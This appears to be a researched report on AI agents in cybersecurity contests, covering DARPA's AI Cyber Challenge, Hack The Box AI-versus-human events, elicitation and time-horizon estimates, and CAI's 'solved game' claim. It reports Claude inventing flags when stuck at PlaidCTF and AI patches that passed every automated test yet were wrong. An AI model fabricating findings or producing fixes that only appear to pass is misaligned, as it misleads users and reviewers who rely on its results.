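Reports give the share of planted flaws found as either 77% or 86%. The systems found 54, which is 77% of the 70 planted flaws DARPA first announced. The contest's administrator later corrected the total to 63, which raised the share found to 86% and the share patched from 61% to 68%, with no change in the systems' results. The 77% and 86% figures both combine the work of seven systems. Team Atlanta's 43 proofs, some of which may have been for real flaws, cover at most 68% of the planted ones.

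Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. That average can't include the 20 planted flaws that nobody patched.

The slides that Carney, DARPA's programme manager, used in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* define the $152 average as the cost of one successful task, which could be a proof, a patch, a report judgement or a bundle. The ACTION AI Institute, which supported Shellphish's research, instead presents it as the cost of finding and patching one flaw, but one repaired flaw could count as several tasks.

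The average of $152 per success also seems to include duplicates. At that rate, the teams' total spending of $359,000 would pay for about 2,400 successes, but Zhang and colleagues' figures imply only about 430 correct submissions without duplicates. Lacrosse alone sent more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Team Atlanta spent about $3,300 per correct patch and Theori about $1,600, not counting the cost of building the systems.

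### How hard the challenges were

Zhang and colleagues also tested simpler tools on the planted flaws in a laboratory. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws. A basic patching agent, when given a working proof, correctly patched 31, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, patched 33. They conclude that a system that reliably applied such methods would have finished in the top three.

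The finalists found 22 flaws that ordinary fuzzing had missed. Fourteen were in Java, where fuzzing alone found only 4 of 23 flaws. According to the paper, the finalists found these flaws mainly because the language models could work out complicated file formats from the source code and construct inputs to match. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges that showed the systems a recent code change, which was a strong hint about where to look.

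Patches were less dependable. In the laboratory, 38% of Claude Code's patches and 46% of the basic agent's passed every automated test, but experts who read them found they were wrong. Some agents' patches stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without correcting its cause. Another prevented a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The two leading teams did better in the final, where 16% and 21% of their patches were wrong.

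The results were much better than in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA (2024) reports that in August 2024, nearly 40 systems worked on five projects, including the Linux kernel, and together found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. There were 59 planted flaws in all, so the systems found 37% and patched 25%. They also found one real flaw, in the database program SQLite. Each patch took an average of two hours to produce.

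The improvement can't all be due to better systems, because the contest changed too. In the semifinal, a team could earn points for a patch only if it also proved that the flaw existed, which disadvantaged systems that were better at repairing flaws than finding them. The final dropped this rule, used a standard format for the projects and gave teams larger budgets. Language models also improved between the two rounds. RoboDuck placed first in the semifinal (Theori, *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round*, 2024) and third in the final.

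### No human baseline

No people attempted the same challenges, so the results cannot show whether the systems were better, faster or cheaper than human experts. A skilled team might have found the nine planted flaws that every system missed, or might have struggled to read so much code in six or twelve hours. The team could also have run a fuzzer, which would have found about half the planted flaws.

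DARPA's comparisons with human work therefore rest on evidence from outside the contest. In its press release, DARPA compares the $152 with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. In a conversation published by DARPA, Kathleen Fisher calls the sum "super, super cheap" compared with the time a person would need. However, bounties pay for flaws that nobody planted, in real systems that other people may already have searched, and the $152 could be the cost of judging one report.

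The final also had no live attackers, so it measured how well machines repair code before an attack, not how well they hold off an opponent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that organisers of future contests enter simple systems of their own as a reference. That would show how much a team's design adds, but comparing machines with people would still require human entrants.

### Use since the final

To accept their prizes, the finalists had to publish their systems as open-source software. Trail of Bits said in August 2025 that anyone could run Buttercup on a laptop. In March 2026, however, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, 2026) reported that the seven systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that had built them, because they depended on the contest's cloud infrastructure, which no longer existed. The paper describes a common framework, also called OSS-CRS, meant to solve this problem. After adapting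 Atlantis to it, Chin found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight projects, three of them high-severity.

Several teams have since reported larger numbers, which Woeste collects in *Hack to the Future* for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). FuzzingBrain, the system from the fourth-placed team, found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. The projects' maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. Team Atlanta found 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, with nine fixed and eight more confirmed. 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 in the Linux kernel and related components and 10 in other programs. The confirmed cases are good evidence that the systems can find flaws outside a contest, but Woeste doesn't say how many false reports they produced or how much people helped.

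The real flaws from the final needed a lot of human checking. Zhang and colleagues now count 25, of which the systems patched 12. Woeste describes how the security firm Ada Logics reproduced 27 candidate issues, some of which were not security problems. For example, the maintainers of Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, warn users to expect any type of exception when the library processes a file, so they don't treat an input that triggers one as a vulnerability.

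Patches still need human review. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, reports that the OSS-CRS team manually reviewed 630 AI-written patches and found that between 20% and 40% were wrong despite passing every automatic check. Choosing among patches from several systems improved the results but did not eliminate the errors. OpenSSF plans to have people check reports and patches before maintainers receive them.

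## Hack The Box's contests between AI agents and human teams, 2025

In March 2025, AI agents and human teams attempted the same challenges in two online jeopardy-format contests on Hack The Box. In AI vs Humans, several agents solved 19 of 20 challenges, and the best agent finished about 20th. In Cyber Apocalypse, which was larger and harder, the best agent solved 20 of 62 challenges and finished 859th out of 8,129 teams. Palisade Research, which tests the capabilities of AI systems, set up the AI tracks, and two of its researchers, Petrov and Volkov, analysed the results.

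The agents ran on language models from early 2025. Anthropic's most advanced model at the time was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025).

### Crowdsourced elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a particular task. A low score may reflect the evaluator's choice of tools, prompts and running time as much as the model's ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as training a model with five to twenty times more computing power.

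Petrov and Volkov call the resulting underestimate the "evals gap". The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, a news report on their study, gives the example of CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark on which models at first did poorly. Google's Project Naptime later adjusted the set-up and achieved a 100% success rate on the benchmark's memory attacks. Similarly, Palisade's agent used a simple prompting strategy to solve 95% of InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level challenges, well ahead of earlier attempts.

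In crowdsourced elicitation, the evaluator offers prizes and lets outside teams build the harnesses. Each team's score is a lower bound on what AI can do, so the evaluator can use the highest score as the best available estimate. Petrov and Volkov paid $7,500 in bounties for the two contests. They also got solving times from many people, which an evaluator would otherwise have to pay for.

Of the four AI agents that entered Cyber Apocalypse, one solved 32% of the challenges, while the other three solved between two and five each, or 3% to 8%. An evaluator who had tested only one of those three would have concluded that AI could barely compete. The agents may have differed in their models and running times as well as their harnesses, so it is impossible to tell from the results how much the harness contributed.

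The method depends on who enters, and four entries is a small number. Outside teams can usually use only models that are already released, so a contest comes too late to inform the decision to release one. Petrov and Volkov recommend the method as a complement to evaluators' own tests.

### The rules and entrants of AI vs Humans

AI vs Humans began on 14 March and lasted 48 hours. CTFtime describes the contest's challenges as cryptography and reverse engineering, ranging from very easy to medium difficulty. The organisers chose puzzles that entrants could solve on their own computers, which made it easier for builders of simple agents to take part. The contest therefore left out web attacks and binary exploitation, which feature heavily in harder events.

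The team behind CAI, an open-source agent framework from the Spanish company Alias Robotics, spent about 500 hours preparing a custom system. Another team, Imperturbable, spent 17 hours improving the prompts for two existing agents, EnIGMA and Claude Code. Anthropic also took part, entering Claude.

Published accounts disagree about how many teams took part. In a later paper on CAI, Balassone and colleagues count 163, less than half the total in the organisers' account, Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025). Claude's results come from Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025).

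| Account | All teams | AI entries | AI entries with 19 solves | Best AI place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box | 403 | 8 | 5 | 20th |
| Petrov and Volkov, with details from The Decoder | 400 | 7 | 4 | Top 5% |
| Anthropic | 161 | 8 | – | – |
| Balassone and colleagues | 163 | – | – | 21st |

The larger totals probably include every registered team, while the smaller ones include only active teams. Hack The Box reports about 150 active human teams, which with eight AI entries makes about 158, close to Anthropic's 161. Hack The Box also writes that the agents faced "403 human teams", but that figure seems to include the AI entries, because the same article ranks the best agent 20th among 403 teams. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* repeats the phrase and dates the contest to April, when Hack The Box published its article.

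The counts of successful agents, five of eight and four of seven, would agree if Palisade's data left out one entry that solved 19 challenges. The Decoder mentions six AI teams, which would fit if one team entered two agents. Both explanations are guesses. By either count, more than half the AI entries missed only one challenge.

The choice of total number of teams has a larger effect on the headline result, because 20th place is in the top 5% of 403 teams but only the top 13% of 161.

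### How the agents placed

CAI did best among the AI agents. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report in *CAI* that it had solved 19 challenges and was sixth overall after three hours. It was also the first entrant, human or AI, to solve a challenge called ThreeKeys, four minutes ahead of a human team. Its builders switched it off at the three-hour mark, and other teams overtook it during the remaining 45 hours.

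Nineteen human teams eventually solved all 20 challenges, so an entrant that missed one could place no higher than 20th. Among entrants with the same number of points, the faster ranked higher. CAI missed one challenge and placed 20th because of its speed in the first three hours.

Petrov and Volkov found that the median progress of the three leading agents stayed close to that of the ten leading human teams for about two hours. The typical human team solved far fewer challenges. Some of the top human players told Palisade that they had years of professional experience with such contests, and one had played for several internationally ranked teams.

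Agents gained some of their speed by working on several challenges at once. Anthropic ran multiple copies of Claude in parallel, and its staff think more copies might have been even faster. Many of the top human teams had five members who could also divide the work, although a team of two finished second. The scoreboard rankings therefore compare whole teams rather than the speed of one person with that of one copy of a model.

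Hack The Box calls the AI entries autonomous, but CAI's builders describe theirs as "mostly autonomous" with minimal human supervision, so it may not meet the strict definition.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also conclude that AI teams are more consistent than human teams, because most AI scores were close to 15,900 points while human scores ranged from about 8,000 to 16,000. This comparison favours the agents because their builders had prepared for the event, whereas the human field was open to anyone, and because several agents scored just below the maximum.

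### Claude's late start

Claude solved 19 challenges and finished 30th out of 161 teams, fourth among the AI entries. It started 32 minutes late because Keane Lucas, the Anthropic researcher in charge, was moving house and, he told Axios, was carrying a couch when the contest opened. After starting the program, he went back to moving while Claude read the challenge files, worked on them and submitted flags by itself.

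Claude started late but made up time quickly. Axios describes a contest, apparently this one, in which Claude solved 11 of 20 challenges in its first ten minutes and five more in the next ten. When Anthropic plotted the results as if Claude had started on time, Claude kept pace with the fastest human team for about 17 minutes. On that adjusted timeline, Claude would have finished 22nd overall and first among the AI entries.

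The claim to first place among the agents depends on a narrow margin. CAI captured its last flag 30 minutes before any other AI team. If that flag decided the order of teams with equal points, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggest, subtracting 32 minutes from Claude's times would put it at most two minutes ahead of CAI. The adjusted place of 22nd is also hard to reconcile with the official ranking, since an agent that overtook CAI should have finished 20th or 21st. Anthropic does not explain the difference.

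Anthropic adjusted only Claude's start time, although some human teams in the weekend contest probably started late too. The adjustment is useful for judging how fast Claude worked, but less useful for judging where it would have placed if everyone had started on time. The delay could have lowered Claude's rank by at most ten places. It probably did not prevent Claude from solving any challenge, because more than 47 hours remained.

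### The challenge that every agent missed

No agent solved the last of the 20 challenges. Hack The Box suggested two possible reasons but confirmed neither, and one was that the solution required inspecting a running program's memory. It argues that language models read code without running it. That is true of a model by itself, but an agent with a command line can run code. CAI, for instance, had used Kali Linux in earlier tests, and its builders could have given it tools for inspecting a running program.

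The other possible reason is that the challenge's author had scrambled the program, so a player had to extract pieces of code and put them in the right order before it made sense. An agent could fail at this even with suitable tools. Later in the same article, Hack The Box instead blames the data format and recommends models that can interpret images, which does not clearly follow from either explanation.

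This challenge was also the hardest for human teams. About 21 of the roughly 153 active human teams (14%) solved it, the lowest rate for any of the 20 challenges. Those 21 include the 19 teams that solved all 20.

Strong human teams did much better than that average. Claude, in 30th place, was the fourth-ranked agent, so the top 30 included 26 human teams. At least 19 of those 26 solved the challenge, but no agent did. Difficulty alone does not fully explain this gap, because some agents matched these teams on the other 19 challenges. The agents' failures may have a common cause, since builders had only a few leading models to choose from. CAI also stopped after three hours, while human teams could return to the problem the next day.

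### Cyber Apocalypse

Cyber Apocalypse attracted 18,369 people in 8,129 teams. It had 62 challenges in 11 categories, with 77 flags in total because some challenges had more than one. CAI again did best of the AI entries, capturing 30 flags and completing 20 challenges. It placed 859th, just outside the top tenth of all teams and in the top 21% of active ones.

CAI's final place is a poor measure of how well it played, because Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues switched it off after three hours, as they had in AI vs Humans. It was 22nd at that point, and more than 800 teams passed it during the rest of the contest. Nobody knows how many more challenges it would have solved, or whether it had already solved most of those it could.

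The early stop also makes CAI's solve rates hard to compare. In three hours, CAI solved 19 challenges in AI vs Humans and 20 in Cyber Apocalypse, but its solve rate fell from 95% to 32% because Cyber Apocalypse had three times as many challenges. CAI's builders instead compare the number of flags captured, which rose from 19 to 30, and attribute the increase to improvements in their system. But AI vs Humans had only 20 flags, so CAI could not have captured 30 there.

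For the three agents that solved between two and five challenges, the kind of challenge probably mattered more. Many challenges in Cyber Apocalypse required entrants to interact with a remote machine, but most of the builders had designed their agents to work on local files. An agent that can analyse a downloaded program may still fail if its harness cannot keep a connection open or read the remote machine's replies, and such a failure reflects the tools more than the model's knowledge of security.

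Cyber Apocalypse also covered a wider range of skills and included harder tasks. This may matter because, in earlier tests on Hack The Box, CAI beat the fastest human solver on 15 of 18 small puzzles but on only one of 11 complete machines, where an attacker has to chain several steps together. CAI's developers point out that people compete harder to be first on the machines, so part of the difference comes from stronger opposition.

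Preparation may explain some of CAI's lead over the other agents. CAI had taken about 500 hours to build, and its builders had upgraded it since AI vs Humans. However, four entries are too few to separate the effect of that work from the effects of model choice and running time.

### How long a task could the agents manage?

A solve rate depends on how many easy challenges the organisers include. Petrov and Volkov therefore also estimated a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. They used a method from METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems perform long tasks. AI vs Humans was of little use for this estimate because the best agents failed only one challenge. Cyber Apocalypse was more useful because it had plenty of both successes and failures.

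The calculation begins with a human time for each challenge. Petrov and Volkov's chart uses the median solving time among the top 1% of human teams, about 81 teams. A team that never solves a challenge has no solving time for it, and most teams in an open contest solve few of the hard ones. Using the same strong group throughout makes the times for easy and hard challenges more comparable.

Each challenge then becomes a point on the chart, with its human time along the bottom and a mark for whether AI solved it. The successes tend to lie towards the short end and the failures towards the long end, with some overlap. A curve fitted to these points gives the chance of success for a task of any length. Its usual form is:

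chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting finds the values of h and b that best match the actual successes and failures. When t equals h, the chance of success is exactly one half, which happens at 1.3 hours on Petrov and Volkov's curve.

The table shows what a horizon of 78 minutes, or 1.3 hours, would imply under two invented values of b.

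| Time for a top human team | Chance of AI success if b = 1 | Chance of AI success if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 39 minutes | 67% | 80% |
| 60 minutes | 57% | 63% |
| 78 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 156 minutes | 33% | 20% |

The result has been reported in two ways. The Decoder writes that AI had a 50% success rate on problems that took top human teams roughly 78 minutes. This matches the chart's figure of 1.3 hours, which is rounded and could be anything from 75 to 81 minutes. Petrov and Volkov themselves write that agents can "reliably" solve challenges that take a median participant an hour or less.

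Petrov and Volkov give a horizon of one hour for a median participant, while the chart shows 78 minutes for teams in the top 1%. A median participant is slower than a top team, so the horizon should be longer when measured in that person's time. If that person needed twice as long, for example, the 78-minute horizon would become 156 minutes. The one-hour figure therefore cannot be a simple conversion. Petrov and Volkov more likely rounded 78 minutes down to an hour and used "median" to mean the middle solving time among the top teams.

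"Reliably" is also too strong for this curve. In the table's two examples, the chances of success on a one-hour task are only 57% and 63%. The chance rises to 80% for tasks that take a top team about 20 minutes in one example and 39 minutes in the other. The Decoder's version is safer to use because it states the success rate and reference group.

Even 78 minutes is a rough estimate, because a contest records when a team submits a flag but not how long anyone worked on it. A team may have slept, solved something else first or put three people on the same challenge. In an extreme case from CAI's tests on Hack The Box, CAI solved a "very easy" puzzle in 19 seconds, while no human solved it until almost five days after the clock started. People had presumably not been working on it all that time. The best teams in a contest have more reason to work steadily, so their times are more useful but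 still inexact.

Other features of Cyber Apocalypse probably made the horizon too short. CAI ran for only three hours, and it must have accounted for most of the AI successes, because no other agent solved more than five challenges. The chart counts a challenge as a failure whether the agents found it too hard, could not connect to the remote machine or never had time to try it. With longer runs and better tools, the same models could have solved some of those challenges.

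The 78-minute horizon also comes from an earlier generation of models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, found that AI as of April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had. In RAND's earlier study, people with AI help did not do statistically significantly better than people without it, and they almost never solved the harder challenges.

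## Two AI agents entered in human contests during 2025

Claude and CAI, two of the agents that solved 19 of 20 challenges in AI vs Humans, also entered contests designed for people. Claude finished in the top 3% of a contest for students but solved nothing at two events for experts. CAI briefly led more than 1,000 teams in a contest on industrial systems and finished sixth. CAI's developer, Alias Robotics, then declared jeopardy contests a "solved game".

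### Claude at picoCTF

Carnegie Mellon University's student contest, picoCTF, ran from 7 to 17 March 2025. Claude solved 32 of the 41 challenges and placed 297th of 10,460 teams, according to Anthropic. That put it in the top 5% of teams that solved at least one challenge.

Anthropic's Keane Lucas entered Claude on a whim. He told Axios that he was in a hotel when he realised the contest had started, and he pasted the first challenge into Claude.ai, Anthropic's ordinary chat site. After he downloaded a tool that Claude needed, Claude solved the challenge immediately.

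When Claude is used through a chat window, a person replaces the harness and has to copy every file, command and result between Claude and a computer. Claude sees an error only when that person reports it. With its own Kali Linux machine, Claude could run a command, read the error and try again without waiting for a person. It also had the same free security tools as the human players.

Claude progressed slowly in the chat window and faster on Kali Linux, so its final placing probably understates how well it could have done with Kali's tools from the start.

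### No solves at two expert events

At PlaidCTF, which began on 4 April, Claude made many attempts and solved nothing. *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You*, the summary of Lucas's DEF CON talk (2025), reports that it made up flags when it got stuck. Wrong answers usually carry no penalty in a jeopardy contest, but a customer who received an invented security finding would have no scoring server to reject it.

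Claude solved no challenges at PlaidCTF, and neither did about 70% of the teams. The contest was too hard to distinguish Claude from those teams, and a score of zero doesn't show how close it came to solving anything. Claude did finish behind the roughly 30% of teams that solved at least one challenge.

Claude scored zero again in the DEF CON qualifier on 12–14 April, as Anthropic had expected after PlaidCTF. SRLabs, a security research company that played in the final, writes in *Competing at the DEF CON CTF finals 2025* that the main DEF CON contest is widely considered the most prestigious CTF.

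In the spring contests, Lucas used Claude 3.7 Sonnet through Claude.ai and Claude Code, and his team gave little help beyond installing software.

### A fast start at the Airbnb contest

An invitation-only contest that Airbnb held from 24 to 26 June showed Claude's speed and its limits most clearly. About 180 teams of up to five people from technology companies took part. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour and climbed to fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th.

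After a fast start, Claude's score almost stopped rising while at least 35 teams overtook it. At its initial pace, it would have solved all 30 challenges in less than two and a half hours. Most of the challenges Claude could solve took it minutes, and much more time made little difference to the rest. This fits the time-horizon estimate from Cyber Apocalypse, in which agents failed more often on tasks that took people longer.

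Running several copies of a model at once, as Anthropic did at Hack The Box, can make such a curve steeper at the start. The curve may have flattened later because Claude lacked the skill for the remaining challenges, or because it lost track of long attempts as its context window filled up, a problem Anthropic met in other contests. Anthropic had released Claude 4 by then but does not say which model it entered.

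### How CAI works

CAI (Cybersecurity AI) is a framework for building agents, so its performance depends on the model its users connect to it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe six main parts: agents, tools, handoffs, patterns, turns and human oversight. Each agent has instructions for a particular role and uses tools to run commands, search the web and write code. A handoff passes control from one agent to another, and a pattern sets out which agents work together and how. CAI includes patterns for attacking systems, hunting for bug bounties and defending networks. Work proceeds in turns, each of which ends when an agent decides that nothing more needs doing or a person intervenes. Human oversight lets a person interrupt an agent at any point from the keyboard.

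CAI's builders place it at the highest of their four levels of autonomy. They also write that fully autonomous security systems "remain premature" and that timely human guidance improved CAI's results, especially on difficult cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges.

In the spring of 2025, CAI's builders tested seven models on 23 challenges, using the same simple agent, which could only run Linux commands. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19, the most of any model, and a small version of Qwen 2.5 solved the fewest, eight. The builders then chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet for CAI's tests on Hack The Box, so CAI and Anthropic's entry may have used the same model in AI vs Humans. By the autumn, CAI ran mainly on alias1, a model Alias Robotics had specialised for security work.

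### CAI at the Dragos contest

Dragos, an industrial security company, held a 48-hour contest from 29 to 31 October 2025. It covered operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as power stations and factories. In most of the 34 challenges, players examined evidence, including malware, event logs and recordings of industrial network traffic.

The figures for CAI's run come from *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), a paper by CAI's builders. The table compares CAI's score with that of Gr1dGuardi4ns, the human team that won.

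| Hours into the contest | CAI | Gr1dGuardi4ns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 2,900 | 7,300 |
| 7 | 11,700 | 8,700 |
| 10 | 15,100 | 15,900 |
| 24 | 18,900 | 18,900 |
| 48 | 18,900 | 19,900 |

CAI fell behind at first, partly because several short challenges needed a person to take part. It then sped up and reached 10,000 points after 5.42 hours, about ten minutes before the fastest human team. It held first place between hours seven and eight. It scored its last points after 20.3 hours, and its builders stopped it at 24 hours. Five human teams were ahead of it by the end of the contest.

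Stopping early probably made little difference to CAI's result. It had already solved 32 of the 34 challenges. Of the remaining two, one was not solved by any team, and the other, worth 1,000 points, was solved only by the top three. CAI had tried the second and failed, even with human help. At best, another day would have brought it level with those three teams, at 19,900 points. Its builders say they stopped because they had planned to limit the experiment to a day and judged that the last challenges needed knowledge or insight beyond the agent's abilities.

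People fetched the challenges for CAI, submitted its flags and gave it occasional advice, so it was not an autonomous entry in this contest. In one 400-point challenge, CAI found the flag within about 90 seconds, but the contest server recorded it more than six and a half minutes after CAI started, partly because a person had to submit it.

The builders also took every official hint, although each one carried a point deduction. They say this lowered CAI's final score, but the hints presumably also made CAI faster. Their published scores leave out the deductions for all teams, so CAI's lead may have been smaller on the official scoreboard.

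Alias Robotics often repeats that CAI was 37% faster than the top five human teams. This figure compares average points per hour up to the 10,000-point mark, which were 1,846 for CAI and 1,347 for the five teams. One of those teams, hxteam, took more than 20 hours to reach that mark but still finished second. Without hxteam, CAI's advantage falls to 18%, and it is only 3% over the fastest human team. The comparison also depends on the milestone, since four of the five teams reached 5,000 points before CAI did, but CAI beat all five to 15,000.

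### The "solved game" claim

After the autumn contests, Balassone and colleagues, who all work for Alias Robotics, wrote that jeopardy contests had become "a solved game for well-engineered AI agents". They argue that such contests now measure computing speed rather than skill, and that organisers should switch to the attack-defence format. Their main evidence is CAI's record in five contests.

| Contest | Teams | Highest place | Final place | Solved | Running time |
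|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs Humans | 163 | 6th | 21st | 19 of 20 flags | 3 hours |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 | 22nd | 859th | 30 of 77 flags | 3 hours |
| Dragos | Over 1,000 | 1st | 6th | 32 of 34 challenges | 24 hours |
| Pointer Overflow | 635 | 14th | 21st | 58 challenges | 24 hours |
| NeuroGrid | 155 | 1st | 1st | 41 of 45 flags | 48 hours |

CAI's one overall win was at NeuroGrid, which Balassone and colleagues describe as a contest between AI teams. They also count Dragos as a first place because CAI led there for about an hour. CAI's best final place against people was sixth. That is an excellent result in a field of more than 1,000, but five human teams finished ahead of it, which casts doubt on the claim that these contests are solved.

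CAI's results also varied more than the claim implies. It solved more than 90% of the challenges in three of the contests, but captured only 39% of the flags at Cyber Apocalypse and earned 72% of the points at Pointer Overflow. Its builders stopped it early in both of those contests, so it might have scored higher if it had kept running.

Pointer Overflow, a contest run by the University of Wisconsin–Stevens Point, lasted 64 days. CAI joined on day 51 and ran for a total of 24 hours. It solved 44 challenges in the first eight and a half hours but only 14 in the rest, fewer than one an hour. Despite this slowdown, Balassone and colleagues estimate that it would have reached the maximum score of 16,000 points after about 80 hours.

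Some of the comparisons with people are flawed. Balassone and colleagues compare a 95% solve rate for AI teams in AI vs Humans with 71% for "top human teams", although 19 human teams solved every challenge. They also claim a twentyfold speed advantage over people. They base this on NeuroGrid, where CAI took 64 minutes to earn a score that they say took "human teams" more than 24 hours, but earlier in the paper they attribute the slower time to a rival in what they call a field of AI teams.

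The company's broader claim that CAI works 11 times faster than people has a similar weakness. The figure compares total times across 54 challenges, and three very easy puzzles that nobody on Hack The Box solved for days appear to make up 64% of the human total. Without those three, the ratio falls to about four. People were faster than CAI overall in binary exploitation and cryptography.

The list of contests also omits PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier, the events most likely to contradict the claim. Claude scored nothing in either, but those results don't disprove the claim because they came from a different agent and an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Still, a claim that agents had solved the whole format needed results from contests at that level.

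Alias Robotics also has a commercial interest in the answer. Balassone and colleagues present the contest results alongside a case for alias1, which the company sells with unlimited use by subscription. In the set-up they describe, alias1 does most of the work and passes a few steps to Claude Opus 4.5 when measures of uncertainty cross a threshold. One such measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

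Here p is the probability the model gave to each token, or piece of text, it produced. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the perplexity would be about 1.1. At 0.5 it would be 2, which indicates much more uncertainty.

Balassone and colleagues say this arrangement cuts the cost of a billion tokens from $5,940 to $119. The $119 is 2% of the full price and covers only the small share of the work that goes to Claude Opus 4.5. The saving depends on treating alias1 as practically free and ignoring the subscription fee.

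The company's later statements are more cautious. Balassone and colleagues had already acknowledged a "last 5% problem" of challenges that resisted automation. In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (February 2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues listed the Dragos result as sixth place and conceded that CAI had not matched people's strategic reasoning. They propose adding a component that maps possible attacks, calculates the best strategy for each side and advises the agent accordingly. They report that this raised the success rate from 20% to 42.9% in 44 test runs.

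In the company's next comparison, *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) tested several harnesses on 33 past jeopardy challenges from the Cybench benchmark. Every harness used alias2-mini, a newer model from Alias Robotics. The CAI harness solved seven challenges, while Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both general coding agents, solved 15 each. A new system called CSI, which ran four harnesses in parallel and shared findings between them, solved 19.

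They had chosen a mid-range model because a stronger one would have solved the easier challenges with any harness. The test therefore provides little evidence of what the best models could do. CAI also had limits of $10 and 100 turns per challenge, which may explain part of its low score, although its recorded spending averaged $22 per challenge. Even so, the company's best system left 14 of 33 challenges unsolved, despite using a current model and challenges that were already public.

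Independent evidence from 2026 supports the "solved game" claim more strongly than the 2025 results did. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) report in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, a University of Warwick study, that agents reliably solve easy and intermediate challenges in cryptography, web and binary exploitation. In the 2026 qualifier for DiceCTF, which they consider top-tier, language models solved every binary exploitation challenge except the hardest, an attack on the Linux kernel.

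Macaulay and colleagues think the change came when harnesses let models use the same debuggers and browsers as people, and context windows became large enough to hold a whole challenge. Hiding a program's structure or making the program bigger now gives little protection, because a model can read large amounts of code much faster than a person can. They found that, as of mid-2026, agents still struggled with advanced mathematical cryptography, flaws specific to one web application's logic, and the hardest kernel attacks. They expect the range of challenges agents can solve to keep growing, partly because new models learn from published solutions.

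The evidence comes from published benchmarks, three interviews, and watching and playing in contests. In the contests described, human teams mostly chose how to use the agents and could correct them, so the results don't show that an autonomous entry would have done as well.

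## Human teams with and without AI help, 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Hack The Box gave the same 36 challenges to teams that directed AI agents and to teams that worked without AI. The AI teams solved more challenges on average and worked faster, but the best human-only team solved all 36, while the best AI team solved 32. The results cannot show how much the AI helped, because teams chose which side to enter. A university study from February 2026 recorded how students used an AI assistant during a contest. It also ran agents on the same challenges.

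### The NeuroGrid results

Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest lasted 72 hours. The company's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers the 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

The AI side's solve rate per active team was 3.2 times the other side's. When Hack The Box compared only the higher-ranked teams on each side, this ratio fell and the speed advantage grew. The team counts below the first row are estimates from the percentages.

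| Teams compared | AI teams | Human-only teams | Solve-rate ratio | AI speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All active teams | 120 | 958 | 3.2 | 43% |
| Top 25% | 30 | 240 | 2.84 | – |
| Top 10% | 12 | 96 | 2.3 | 186% |
| Top 5% | 6 | 48 | 1.69 | 312% |

Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, so a hard challenge that few teams solved counts as much as an easy one. Suppose 40% of AI teams and 20% of other teams solve one challenge, and 4% and 1% solve another. The ratios are 2 and 4, which average 3, but the AI teams have solved only about 2.1 times as many challenges per team.

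The speed figures compare median times among teams that solved a challenge. An advantage of 312% means the top AI teams worked about 4.1 times as fast, so they would need about an hour for a challenge that took their human-only counterparts four. A press release from Hack The Box (2026) presents this as "up to 4.1x more output", which doesn't follow from the speed figure. The top AI teams solved 1.69 times as many challenges in the contest.

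Accounts conflict on how fast ordinary teams were. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams were slightly slower on average, and TechIntelPro writes that lower-ranked AI teams were sometimes 12.5% slower because their agents got stuck in unproductive loops. Both could be consistent with the 43% advantage, since a few very slow solves can raise an average without moving the median.

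The AI advantage also varied by task. The ratio was highest on medium challenges, at 3.89, and fell to 2.97 on hard ones. By field, it ranged from 1.68 in forensics to 5.15 in secure coding. It was about 2 in programming and reverse engineering, and Hack The Box concludes that AI is weaker at work that requires creativity.

A low ratio can also mean that people did well without AI. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes its author's entry, an agent that came fifth on the AI side. In its first phase, running on a free model, the agent solved all four programming challenges, including the hard one. This is evidence against a special weakness in programming.

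### Why 41 flags and 32 challenges can both be right

CAI placed first among the AI teams with 41 of 45 flags, according to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, while Hack The Box gives the best AI score as 32 of 36 challenges. The totals differ because some challenges had more than one flag. One forensics challenge had five, according to 0ca.

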